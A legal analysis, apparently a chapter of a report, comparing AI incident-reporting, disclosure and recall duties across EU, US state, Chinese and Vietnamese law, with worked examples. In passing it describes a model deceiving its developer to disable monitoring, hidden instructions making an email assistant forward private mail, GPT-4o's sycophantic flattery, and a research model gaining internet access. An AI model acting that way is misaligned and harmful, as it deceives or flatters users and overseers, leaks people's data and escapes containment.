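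| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | As in New York | State emergency management agency and attorney general; for the 24-hour report, as in California | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| China, vulnerability rules | A supplier learns of any vulnerability in its product | 2 days | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | In force |
| China, incident-reporting measures | A cybersecurity incident above a set level of seriousness | 1 hour (critical infrastructure); 2 hours (central government bodies); 4 hours (other operators) | Varies; provincial internet regulator for most companies | In force |

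The reporting periods start at different moments, so a shorter one does not always produce an earlier report. In the EU, the 24 hours begin when the manufacturer becomes aware, from reliable evidence, that attackers are exploiting the vulnerability. The Cyber Resilience Act sets no time limit for investigating a suspicion, so a company that examines its logs slowly may postpone the deadline. New York's law makes such a delay harder because, according to the New York State Senate's text, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if it has not finished investigating.

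### Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 14, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. For example, if an email assistant obeys hidden instructions, the reporting period begins when the manufacturer learns that an attacker has used this flaw, even if a researcher had privately demonstrated it earlier. The recitals in Springlex's *Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), an unofficial edition of the Act, exclude vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing from mandatory reporting.

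Even if a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, the reporting deadline may not start to run when a criminal uses one to make a chatbot app write malware. The recitals describe a security breach that affects users or other people, and a jailbreak in the criminal's own account may not breach anyone's security. This reading is also more practical, since the provider of a popular chatbot might otherwise have to file reports constantly.

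The definition of a severe incident includes any incident that could damage the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or that could introduce malicious code. The recitals focus on attacks on the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance, such as planting malicious code in the channel for security updates. An attacker who tampered with a model's parameters before the manufacturer distributed them to an app's users would probably cause an incident of this kind.

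The manufacturer reports in three stages:

1. The early warning, within 24 hours, lists the EU countries where the manufacturer knows the product is available. For a severe incident, it also states whether the manufacturer suspects an unlawful or malicious act.
2. The notification, within 72 hours of becoming aware, gives general information about the product and the vulnerability or incident, what the manufacturer has done, and what users can do. It also indicates how sensitive the information is.
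3. The final report describes the severity and impact, the fix or other measures, and the likely cause of an incident or any known details about the attacker exploiting a vulnerability.

The report goes to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its decisions about product security. ENISA normally receives it at the same time. A manufacturer with no EU base reports in the country of its authorised representative or, if it has none, of its main importer or distributor. If it has none of these, it reports in the country with the most users. The CSIRT that receives the report passes it to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available. Each CSIRT gives its national market surveillance authority the information that authority needs, so a report about an attack can also prompt an inquiry into whether the product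 complied with the law. Under Article 17, reporting does not in itself increase the manufacturer's liability.

ENISA runs the Single Reporting Platform through which manufacturers must file. The first version cannot accept reports directly from a company's software, so staff have to fill in a web form for each event (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October 2026, the platform works only in English and does not yet take voluntary reports, so researchers must contact a national team instead. If the platform is down, manufacturers must file when it returns, but they can alert their national team directly in the meantime.

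Under the Commission's guidance, the duty to report continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. Manufacturers do not have to search their old products for exploited vulnerabilities or report exploitation they knew about before 11 September 2026.

### Why Article 73 does not yet require any reports

The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover an AI product that causes harm through its own mistakes, without a security problem. Article 73 of the AI Act is meant to cover such cases if the system is high-risk. It requires a report if the system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

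- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The periods in the table are maximums. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. It must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

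Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but no provider has to report under it yet. It binds only providers of high-risk systems, and no system is legally high-risk until Article 6, which determines which systems qualify, applies. The regulation that postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 6, left Article 73's date unchanged.

The Act's list of sensitive fields takes effect only through Article 6, and legislators deliberately delayed the classification. An authority that penalised a firm selling recruitment software now would be enforcing that classification early. The firm already knows from the list that its product will be covered, but this is a weak reason to penalise it now.

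Article 73 will have gaps even after the high-risk rules apply. The exemption for high-risk systems already on sale also covers incident reporting, so a recruitment tool that went on sale in 2026 could remain outside Article 73 for years if its design does not change significantly. If the tool wrongly rejects thousands of women because of its training, the AI Act may never require a report. Makers of medical devices and some other regulated products must still report incidents under the laws for those products.

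### Incidents involving the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines, which normally run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the chain of events, the root cause, any patterns the developer noticed while monitoring, and corrective measures.

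The US state laws use a narrower term, "critical safety incident". New York's definition, which closely follows California's, covers four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
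- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The last situation requires a report even if nobody has been hurt. It does not include deception during a test designed to provoke it, so a developer that tempts a model to disable its monitoring does not have to report the model for doing so. If the same model disabled its monitoring while writing code for the company's staff, the developer might have to report it.

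If criminals copy the parameters of a frontier model but have not yet harmed anyone, California does not require an incident report, but a developer that has signed the EU Code must tell the AI Office within five days. The Code's requirement gives officials a chance to act before the criminals use the model.

A New York report can be short, with the developer giving the date, explaining why the event qualifies, describing it in plain words, and stating whether it involved internal use of the model. The reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, but from 2028 the state will publish anonymised totals every year. Developers of frontier models must report qualifying events regardless of their revenue, but the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to those with revenue above $500 million.

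### China's two reporting systems

Since September 2021, China has required suppliers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry's platform within two days. The report must include the product's name, model and version, and the vulnerability's technical features, potential harm and scope. The supplier must also check and repair the vulnerability, and tell the maker of any faulty component.

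Under the rules, researchers generally may not publish a vulnerability before a fix is available, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. For example, a researcher in Shanghai could report a flaw in an American chatbot app to its supplier, but not to another foreign company whose app might have the same flaw.

Separate measures on cybersecurity incidents have applied since 1 November 2025. They cover companies that run networks or provide services over them in China, including providers of online AI services. These companies must report any incident that is at least "relatively major", the second-lowest of four levels. A leak of more than one million people's personal data would qualify, as would direct losses above five million yuan. The report must give the type of incident, its effects, the company's response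 and the preliminary cause, but companies can add details later if they do not have them in time. They must send a full review within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

Neither system is designed to handle harmful chatbot answers. The Interim Measures on generative AI require a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities, but set no deadline.

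### One attack, from Monday morning

Suppose a German company sells an AI email assistant as a desktop app in the EU and California. It built the app on another company's model. At 09:00 on Monday 7 December 2026, its security team confirms that criminals are using hidden instructions in messages to make the assistant forward private mail. The company switches off automatic forwarding at 15:00 and releases an update on Wednesday. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, its reports to the German response team and ENISA fall due as follows:

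- Tuesday 8 December, 09:00: the early warning.
- Thursday 10 December, 09:00: the fuller notification.
- Monday 21 December: the final report, if the 14 days run from the decision to switch off forwarding. If they run from the update, it is due on Wednesday 23 December.

Under Article 14, time runs from when a "corrective or mitigating measure" is available, so the earlier date is safer. The platform's reminders could mislead the company, because ENISA's counter adds 48 hours to the time of the first submission. If the company files the early warning at 13:00 on Monday, the platform will show the next report as due at 13:00 on Wednesday, although the legal deadline is still Thursday morning.

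The stolen mail also contains personal data. Under the EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, a company that decides how and why the data is used must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the assistant's business customers make those decisions, they must notify the authority, and the assistant's provider must alert them without undue delay.

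None of the AI-specific laws requires a report from the company:

- Article 73 of the AI Act does not apply, because no system is legally high-risk yet. An ordinary email assistant would probably not be high-risk even after December 2027.
- Article 55 and the Code of Practice apply to providers of models with systemic risk, and the company only uses someone else's model.
- California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models. Even the model's developer would not have to report, since stolen mail is not a critical safety incident. California's general data breach law may still apply.
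- The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

China's rules do not apply either, because the company does not offer the app there. If it did, it would have to report the vulnerability to the ministry by Wednesday, even if no criminal had found it.

### The dispute over early reporting

Early reporting lets other countries' response teams warn potential victims before a fix is ready. It also puts information about unrepaired vulnerabilities in one database, which cyberresilienceact.eu warns could become a "shopping list for attackers" if it leaked. In October 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, more than 50 security specialists objected to the early reporting requirement in an open letter. They feared that hackers would break into the database and that governments would use it for spying. They wanted manufacturers to report only after a fix was available,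 and a ban on using the reports for intelligence or attacks.

Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline. They exempted good-faith research, as the letter had asked, but Articles 14 to 17 do not prohibit using the reports for intelligence. The main safeguard is that the early reports contain little technical detail. The 72-hour notification needs only the "general nature" of the exploit, and the full description normally comes after the fix. The EU database also covers only vulnerabilities that someone is already exploiting. This makes it less useful to spies, but a flaw that one gang has used against ten companies may still work against thousands of others.

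The first response team can also delay passing a report to other countries. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), it must first conclude that the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits and that ordinary restrictions on handling the report would not be enough. At least one of these must also be true:

- The manufacturer expects to provide a fix or other effective protection within 72 hours. If it does not, the team must share the report.
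- The report contains enough information for someone to build an attack.
- The team can give its counterparts enough information to protect people without the full report.
- The team is acting as an intermediary in a coordinated disclosure, and the parties have not yet agreed to share the details.

The team may also withhold a report from a particular country's team if a cyberattack or poor security makes it unsafe to share with that team, or stop all sharing through the platform if attackers may have compromised the platform. ENISA still gets the report in these cases. It gets a reduced version of the 72-hour notification only in "particularly exceptional circumstances", for example when sharing would create an imminent high risk.

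These rules limit who receives a report, but the manufacturer must still send it to the first team, which decides whether to delay sharing it with others. Under Article 14, this applies even if the manufacturer does not trust that team's security.

The objection is stronger in China, where the government receives reports of vulnerabilities that attackers may not know about. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), published by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry's platform shares these reports with China's national response centre. The centre's partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service, so intelligence officers could have access to the reports. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the reporting rules probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' greater use of previously unknown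 vulnerabilities. But the evidence does not show how many of the reported vulnerabilities intelligence officers have used in attacks, and the increase that Microsoft observed could have had other causes.

Alibaba Cloud's experience shows the pressure on Chinese companies to report to the government. In November 2021 one of its engineers found a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a vast number of products. Alibaba Cloud told the tool's maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation on 24 November, in line with coordinated disclosure practice, but did not promptly tell the ministry. The ministry learned of the flaw from another organisation on 9 December, around the time it became public. It then suspended Alibaba Cloud from its threat-sharing partnership for six months, but did not announce a fine.

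The legal basis for the penalty was doubtful, because the two-day deadline applies to a product's supplier and Alibaba Cloud did not supply Log4j. But the penalty made it clear to other companies that the government expected prompt reports. If Alibaba Cloud had reported within two days, the Chinese government would have known about one of the most dangerous software flaws of the decade almost two weeks before the public did.

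### The first months of EU reporting

There is little public evidence yet on how the EU system is working. ENISA's guidance on the platform does not include the number of reports, and its first report on trends is not due until September 2028. The day before the duty began, Bitkom's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a press release from the German digital industry association, reported that only three in ten companies were prepared. heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reported on 1 December that the German government's first review found the reporting procedures in operation but identified problems with testing bodies and capacity.

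## Informing the businesses and people who use the product

A report to an authority does not by itself warn the hospital or employer using the product. The EU AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the firms that build on them. The duties to supply instructions with a high-risk system and to report problems to its provider start with the other high-risk rules in December 2027 and August 2028. Even then, neither the provider nor its customers will have an express duty to tell the developer of the underlying model about a flaw they find.

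### Instructions for use

Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text. The instructions must cover at least:

- the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and anything likely to affect them
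- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- how people should oversee the system
- any changes the provider planned at the first conformity assessment
- the hardware the system needs, its expected lifetime, and its maintenance and updates.

The provider only has to say how well the system works for particular groups of people "when appropriate". A recruitment firm could therefore decide that it didn't need to give separate figures for men and women, though an authority might disagree.

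Instructions should be specific because deployers must follow them and base their monitoring on them. For example, the instructions for a recruitment tool might state that the provider tested it only on CVs for office jobs, that it is less accurate for people with long career breaks, and that a recruiter should read every CV it ranks low. A warning that "results may be inaccurate" would not help an employer decide when to distrust a score.

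Consumers have no right to these instructions because the definition of a deployer in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A deployer that uses a high-risk system in a listed field to help make decisions about people, such as job applicants, must tell them it is doing so. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Neither rule requires the employer to mention the system's known weaknesses.

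### Documentation for downstream providers

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to firms that intend to build the model into their own systems. It must give these firms a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own legal duties. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, licence, and information about the data used to train and test it.

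Annex XII does not mention test results or known flaws. The developer must record its evaluation results in separate documentation, but only has to show it to the AI Office and national authorities if they request it. A recruitment firm may therefore know how many parameters a model has without knowing whether it gives applicants with foreign names lower scores. The firm could argue that it lacks the "good understanding" Article 53 entitles it to. The developer could reply that the details are trade secrets, which the article also protects.

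According to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, developers that signed the chapter commit to keeping their documentation current and giving downstream providers the relevant parts. Developers of free, open-source models do not have to keep or provide this documentation if they publish the parameters, architecture and usage information, unless the model poses systemic risk.

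The written agreement between a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers could fill some of these gaps. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that postponed the high-risk rules, added AI models to the list of supplies that need such an agreement. The AI Office may also publish voluntary contract terms. But a small recruitment firm has little power to negotiate with a large developer, and a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may not know who uses it.

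The same regulation created a more specific right to information, but it will probably not help most firms that build on a model. If a business turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. This would help a firm that adapts a finished chatbot for recruitment, but the rule as worded does not cover a firm that builds its own system on a model, because a model alone is not a system. The original provider can also avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

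### When a user or customer becomes a provider

A business can become a provider by using an ordinary AI system for a high-risk purpose. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates. On their reading of Article 25, the employer immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the required testing and documentation, even if someone checks the results by hand.

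Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 could change this outcome. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the chatbot were already high-risk for this reason, the company supplying it would be the provider and the employer would be only a deployer.

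Different rules apply to models. When a firm builds a product on an unchanged model, the model's developer keeps the duties for the model unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A firm that trains the model further becomes a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

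Few firms will reach that threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

- **Original training:** 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- **Threshold:** one third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP
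- **The recruitment firm's training:** 200,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each, used three times, is 6 × 10^8 tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP

The firm has used about one eight-thousandth of the threshold amount. To become a model provider, it would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion tokens.

If the firm does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. In this example, the lower threshold would apply unless the Commission had designated the model as posing systemic risk. It is about one-sixtieth of the threshold based on the original figure, but the firm would still be far below it.

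Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that a new provider that crosses the threshold has obligations only for its own modification. The threshold does not apply to the original developer, whose later training always counts as part of the same model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that whether a change is significant is still decided case by case, so using a third of the original computation only creates a presumption that it is.

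### The alternative test

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. Hacker and Holweg cite research on emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of further training makes a model behave badly in unexpected ways. A firm could also deliberately train a chatbot on hate speech using far less than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

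They would therefore keep the threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured assessment of what could go wrong because of a modification. It draws on an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, likelihood and how easy they are to detect. A firm would become a model provider if it exceeded the computation threshold or the scan revealed major risks. The test would also cover changes that involve no training. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally be a minor change, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files could be a substantial one.

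This would be most useful for products outside the high-risk rules, such as the hate-speech chatbot, where there might otherwise be no duty to assess the modified model. It would add less for recruitment tools, whose providers will have to test them anyway. It would also be harder to apply than a number and would have the same conflict of interest as other self-assessments.

### One flaw, three firms

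Suppose that in 2028 a recruitment firm sells a supermarket chain a new tool built on another company's model. The model gives lower scores to CVs that show a gap for parental leave, so the tool recommends 15% of these applicants for interview when it should recommend 20%.

The supermarket chain is unlikely to notice. If it has 40 such applicants, it will see about 6 recommendations instead of 8, a difference that could easily be chance. Across 500 similar employers, there would be about 3,000 recommendations instead of 4,000, which chance could not plausibly explain. The recruitment firm could see this pattern, but only if it has its customers' results and knows which applicants took leave. The model's developer may never learn who got an interview.

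| Firm | Can it see the flaw? | Can it fix the flaw? | Whom must it tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Only if it tests how the model scores CVs | Yes, by retraining, though this may cause new problems | Downstream providers, to the extent that Article 53 requires |
| Recruitment firm | Yes, with suitable tests or combined results from customers | Partly, for example by removing dates before the model reads a CV | Distributors and, where applicable, employers; also the authority if there is a risk |
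| Supermarket chain | Rarely, because it has too few applicants | No, but it can stop using the tool | The recruitment firm or a distributor, and the authority |

Under Article 26, if the chain has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, which can include a breach of discrimination law, it must immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. It must also keep the tool's logs for at least six months if it controls them.

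Under Article 20, the recruitment firm must then investigate the cause together with the chain and correct the tool or stop supplying it. The firm must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, its other customers.

Information can be lost at several points:

- **From developer to recruitment firm.** The developer may already know that the model penalises career gaps, but Annex XII does not specifically require it to say so.
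- **From employer to recruitment firm.** Each employer sees only a small part of the pattern. One that does notice may hesitate to report it, because the report could amount to admitting unlawful discrimination.
- **From recruitment firm to developer.** Article 20 does not list the model's developer among those the firm must inform. If the firm solves the problem by removing dates from CVs, rival tools built on the same model may go on rejecting parents.
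- **From any of the firms to applicants.** Neither Article 20 nor Article 26 requires anyone to tell the people whom the tool has already wrongly rejected.

The two-way notification duty in China's unofficial Model AI Law would require the recruitment firm and the developer to tell each other about this kind of bias. Public vulnerability advisories in Europe are unlikely to give them this information, because they would not normally cover such bias.

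### Should the duties sit with the developer or the downstream firm?

Hacker and Holweg make an economic case for placing duties on the developer. The developer has the most technical knowledge and can usually prevent a problem most cheaply, because one company acts at the source instead of a thousand acting separately. Gardhouse and colleagues agree for some risks, noting for example that stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable than asking every downstream firm to build its own filter. They add that US software suppliers have sometimes passed responsibility to users who had little practical control over the risk.

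A developer cannot foresee every product that others will build on its model. Hacker and Holweg describe an AI assistant that gives maintenance workers dangerous advice because the company running it connected it to outdated manuals. The developer could not find this mistake by testing the model or correct it by retraining. The company that chose the manuals is in a much better position to prevent the harm.

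Responsibility for the parental leave flaw is harder to assign, because the flaw comes from the model but causes harm only in recruitment. Hacker and Holweg would have the developer run standard tests on the original model and the downstream firm test its finished product in the setting where people will use it. If the developer keeps a copy of the original, the two companies can run the same CVs through both versions to find where the flaw came from. Hacker and Holweg also think it reasonable to attribute a fault to the downstream firm if the original model passed its standard tests. That goes too far here, because those tests may not include any CVs with a career gap.

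Dividing the duties makes sense, but it works only if each firm learns what the others know. The Act's main weakness is that it does not require the recruitment firm to report model flaws to the developer. Such a duty would let the developer fix a flaw once for all its customers. It would need confidentiality rules, since the firm might have to reveal how its product works. Developers would also have to separate model flaws from mistakes in their customers' software.

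It is difficult to tell how much information downstream firms receive in practice, partly because Article 53 does not require developers to publish the documentation they give these firms. Piao, Li and Woods found that some AI vendors had no reporting channel, which suggests that a downstream firm willing to report a flaw to a developer may not always know where to send it. However, their sample was not limited to model developers, and a paying customer may have other contacts at the developer.

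## When the provider must suspend, withdraw or recall a product

A provider that learns its product is faulty can repair it while it stays in use, or take it out of use first. The EU AI Act will mostly let the provider choose, as long as it acts immediately. Vietnam's AI law and China's rules on companion chatbots already include suspension as a possible response to serious danger. California and New York impose no general duty to recall an AI model.

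### Article 20 of the EU AI Act

The duty is in the European Commission's *Article 20*. It starts on the same postponed dates as the other high-risk rules (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 20*).

Providers must act if they "consider or have reason to consider" that a high-risk system they have supplied does not comply with the Act. "Have reason to consider" covers a provider that has the evidence but has not drawn the conclusion. If forty employers complain that a recruitment tool rejects applicants with foreign names, the firm cannot escape the duty by leaving the complaints unread. It also cannot safely avoid collecting evidence, because the Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. The European Commission's text of Article 3 defines the purpose of this monitoring as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

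The provider then has four options:

- **Correct** the system so that it complies, for example by retraining the recruitment tool.
- **Withdraw** it, which means stopping supply of copies that are still in the supply chain.
- **Disable** it.
- **Recall** it from deployers, by getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use.

Disabling a product and recalling it overlap, because the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling. For a hosted tool they are the same, because the provider does both by cutting off its customers' access. The Act defines a recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" one of the results it lists, so a measure that reaches only half the copies still counts as a recall.

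The Act requires the provider to choose among the options "as appropriate" and does not rank them. A mistake in the instructions may need only a corrected document, while a scanner that misses tumours may have to be switched off within an hour.

Slow repairs are harder to judge. Suppose the recruitment firm needs three months to retrain its tool. It can start immediately, but Article 20 does not specify whether employers may keep using the old version in the meantime. The firm would struggle to defend leaving a dangerous tool running when it could switch it off in a minute, but continued use with a warning might be enough if the tool is only slightly less accurate than declared. The article does not mention suspension, though a provider could disable a system temporarily.

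A repair can also be a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment. This adds little delay if the provider does the assessment itself. If a notified body must do it, the provider may be tempted to choose a smaller, weaker fix that avoids the assessment.

### Non-compliance and risk

The provider must correct every non-compliant high-risk system, but has to tell the authorities only if the system also "presents a risk". The European Commission's *Article 79* takes this term from the EU's general law on market surveillance and limits it to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The potential harm must exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, or in normal or foreseeable use, so a surgical robot can carry dangers that would be unacceptable in a toy.

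If the recruitment firm finds that it left its address off the documentation, it must correct the documents and inform its distributors, but it does not have to notify any authority. If it finds that the tool discriminates, it must also investigate immediately and inform the market surveillance authorities and any notified body that issued a certificate.

The provider must investigate and notify once it "becomes aware" of the risk, which seems to require actual knowledge. A firm that should have noticed discrimination but did not may therefore already be breaching its duty to correct the tool, even though it does not yet have to notify anyone.

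A system can also meet every requirement and still be dangerous, for instance because criminals have invented a new attack. Article 20 does not expressly require a correction in that case. The gap is probably small, because the Act's risk management rule requires providers to keep the remaining risk acceptable throughout the system's life. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the system no longer complies.

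### Other laws on correction and suspension

| Law or draft | Trigger | Response | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Provider has reason to consider that a high-risk system does not comply | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall | Enacted, not yet applicable |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13 | Manufacturer has reason to believe that the product or its own procedures do not meet the security requirements | Correct, withdraw or recall | Applies from 11 December 2027 |
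| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | A serious incident | Rectify, temporarily suspend or recall, and notify the authority | In force |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI, Article 14 | Provider discovers illegal content | Stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report | In force |
| China, measures on human-like interaction services, Article 24 | Provider discovers a major safety risk | Take action such as restricting functions or suspending the service | In force |
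| China, Scholars' Draft, Article 56 | A security incident involving critical AI | Take remedial measures and report; the company may interrupt operation | Unofficial proposal |

The duty in Article 13 of the Cyber Resilience Act (EUR-Lex) covers the manufacturer's procedures as well as its product. A company that never reads the vulnerability reports it receives must correct that, even if its app is secure. Importers and distributors have similar duties for products they have supplied. The manufacturer's duty lasts only for the support period, so Article 13 does not oblige it to fix or recall a product if a researcher finds a dangerous weakness a year after support ends.

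Vietnam's duty applies when a serious incident occurs. VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government's translation, defines this as an incident that causes significant harm or poses a risk of causing it, for example to life, property or public order, so a near miss can be enough. The duty is wider than the EU's because it covers systems in every risk class and binds developers as well as providers. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it and help resolve it. According to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, an implementing decree gives providers and deployers 72 hours for a preliminary report on an urgent incident and five working days for other serious incidents.

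China's Interim Measures focus on content. A provider can comply by blocking one kind of answer and retraining the model while the rest of the service keeps running. It must also act against customers who use the service illegally, and may suspend their access. Article 13, reproduced in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires "safe, stable, and sustained services", so a provider that shut down everything at the first illegal answer would have trouble complying.

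The measures on human-like interaction services come closer to a duty to suspend. They took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They cover AI companions and similar services that offer continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service bots, work assistants or educational services. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers who discover a major safety risk must act, for instance by restricting functions or suspending the service, and must keep records.

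The Scholars' Draft, from the group led by Zhang and Yang, unusually puts more emphasis on resuming operation than on stopping it. Developers and providers of critical AI "may" interrupt operation when necessary, but must resume promptly once they have removed the risk. Critical AI includes systems in critical infrastructure, where an interruption can itself be dangerous. The other unofficial Chinese proposal, the Model AI Law, would keep a product offline until a risk from development is resolved.

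### The state laws and SB 1047's shutdown rule

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act contains a general duty to withdraw or recall a model. A developer can still bind itself by promising in its published framework to take a model offline when certain evidence appears. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises the main duties in SB 53.

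The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. In the final version, covered models were mainly those that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and operation of the model and of any modified versions the developer controlled.

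The bill required developers to be able to carry out a shutdown, but left them to decide when to do so. Their written safety protocols had to state the conditions for a shutdown, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Developers also had to consider beforehand whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies running large computing clusters also had to be able to cut off customers who were training or operating models on those clusters.

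The rule did not apply to copies that other people ran on their own computers. If it had, no developer could have published a covered model's parameters, because the developer could never have guaranteed that it could shut down every copy. The exemption also meant that the rule did not apply to the models that are hardest to stop.

The requirement would probably have been easy to meet for hosted models, since a company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off. Its main benefit would have been to make developers decide in advance who could order a shutdown and what evidence would justify it.

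### Rollbacks and pauses by developers

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) made an early case for such planning in *Deployment Corrections*. Drawing on how security teams respond to cyberattacks, they described measures short of a shutdown: blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing a feature or forbidding a particular use. They advised developers to keep control over access to their models, set up dedicated response teams, and agree with business customers in advance that the developer may take these steps.

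Voluntary rules now include some of this. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice commit to act when they no longer consider a model's systemic risk acceptable, which may include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. Users had noticed that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including harmful plans. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late on 27 April as a stopgap, and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

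In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the model's sycophancy to a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had said before release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because its automated evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy.

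None of the duties described above would have required this rollback. ChatGPT was not a high-risk system, nobody had exploited a security weakness, and flattery is not a catastrophic risk as the state laws define it. China's rules on companion services now forbid providers from catering excessively to users, but they exclude general question-and-answer services.

The rollback was quick because OpenAI had a recent version it considered acceptable. A developer cannot use this method if it finds the same fault in every version it has released.

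OpenAI has also stopped work on models before release. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). A broader pause, from 20 September to 1 October, stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

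That system resembles the capability SB 1047 would have required, but OpenAI can change or remove it. The pauses were also less disruptive than suspending a released product would have been, because they delayed the company's research but did not affect its customers.

### Recalls of driving software

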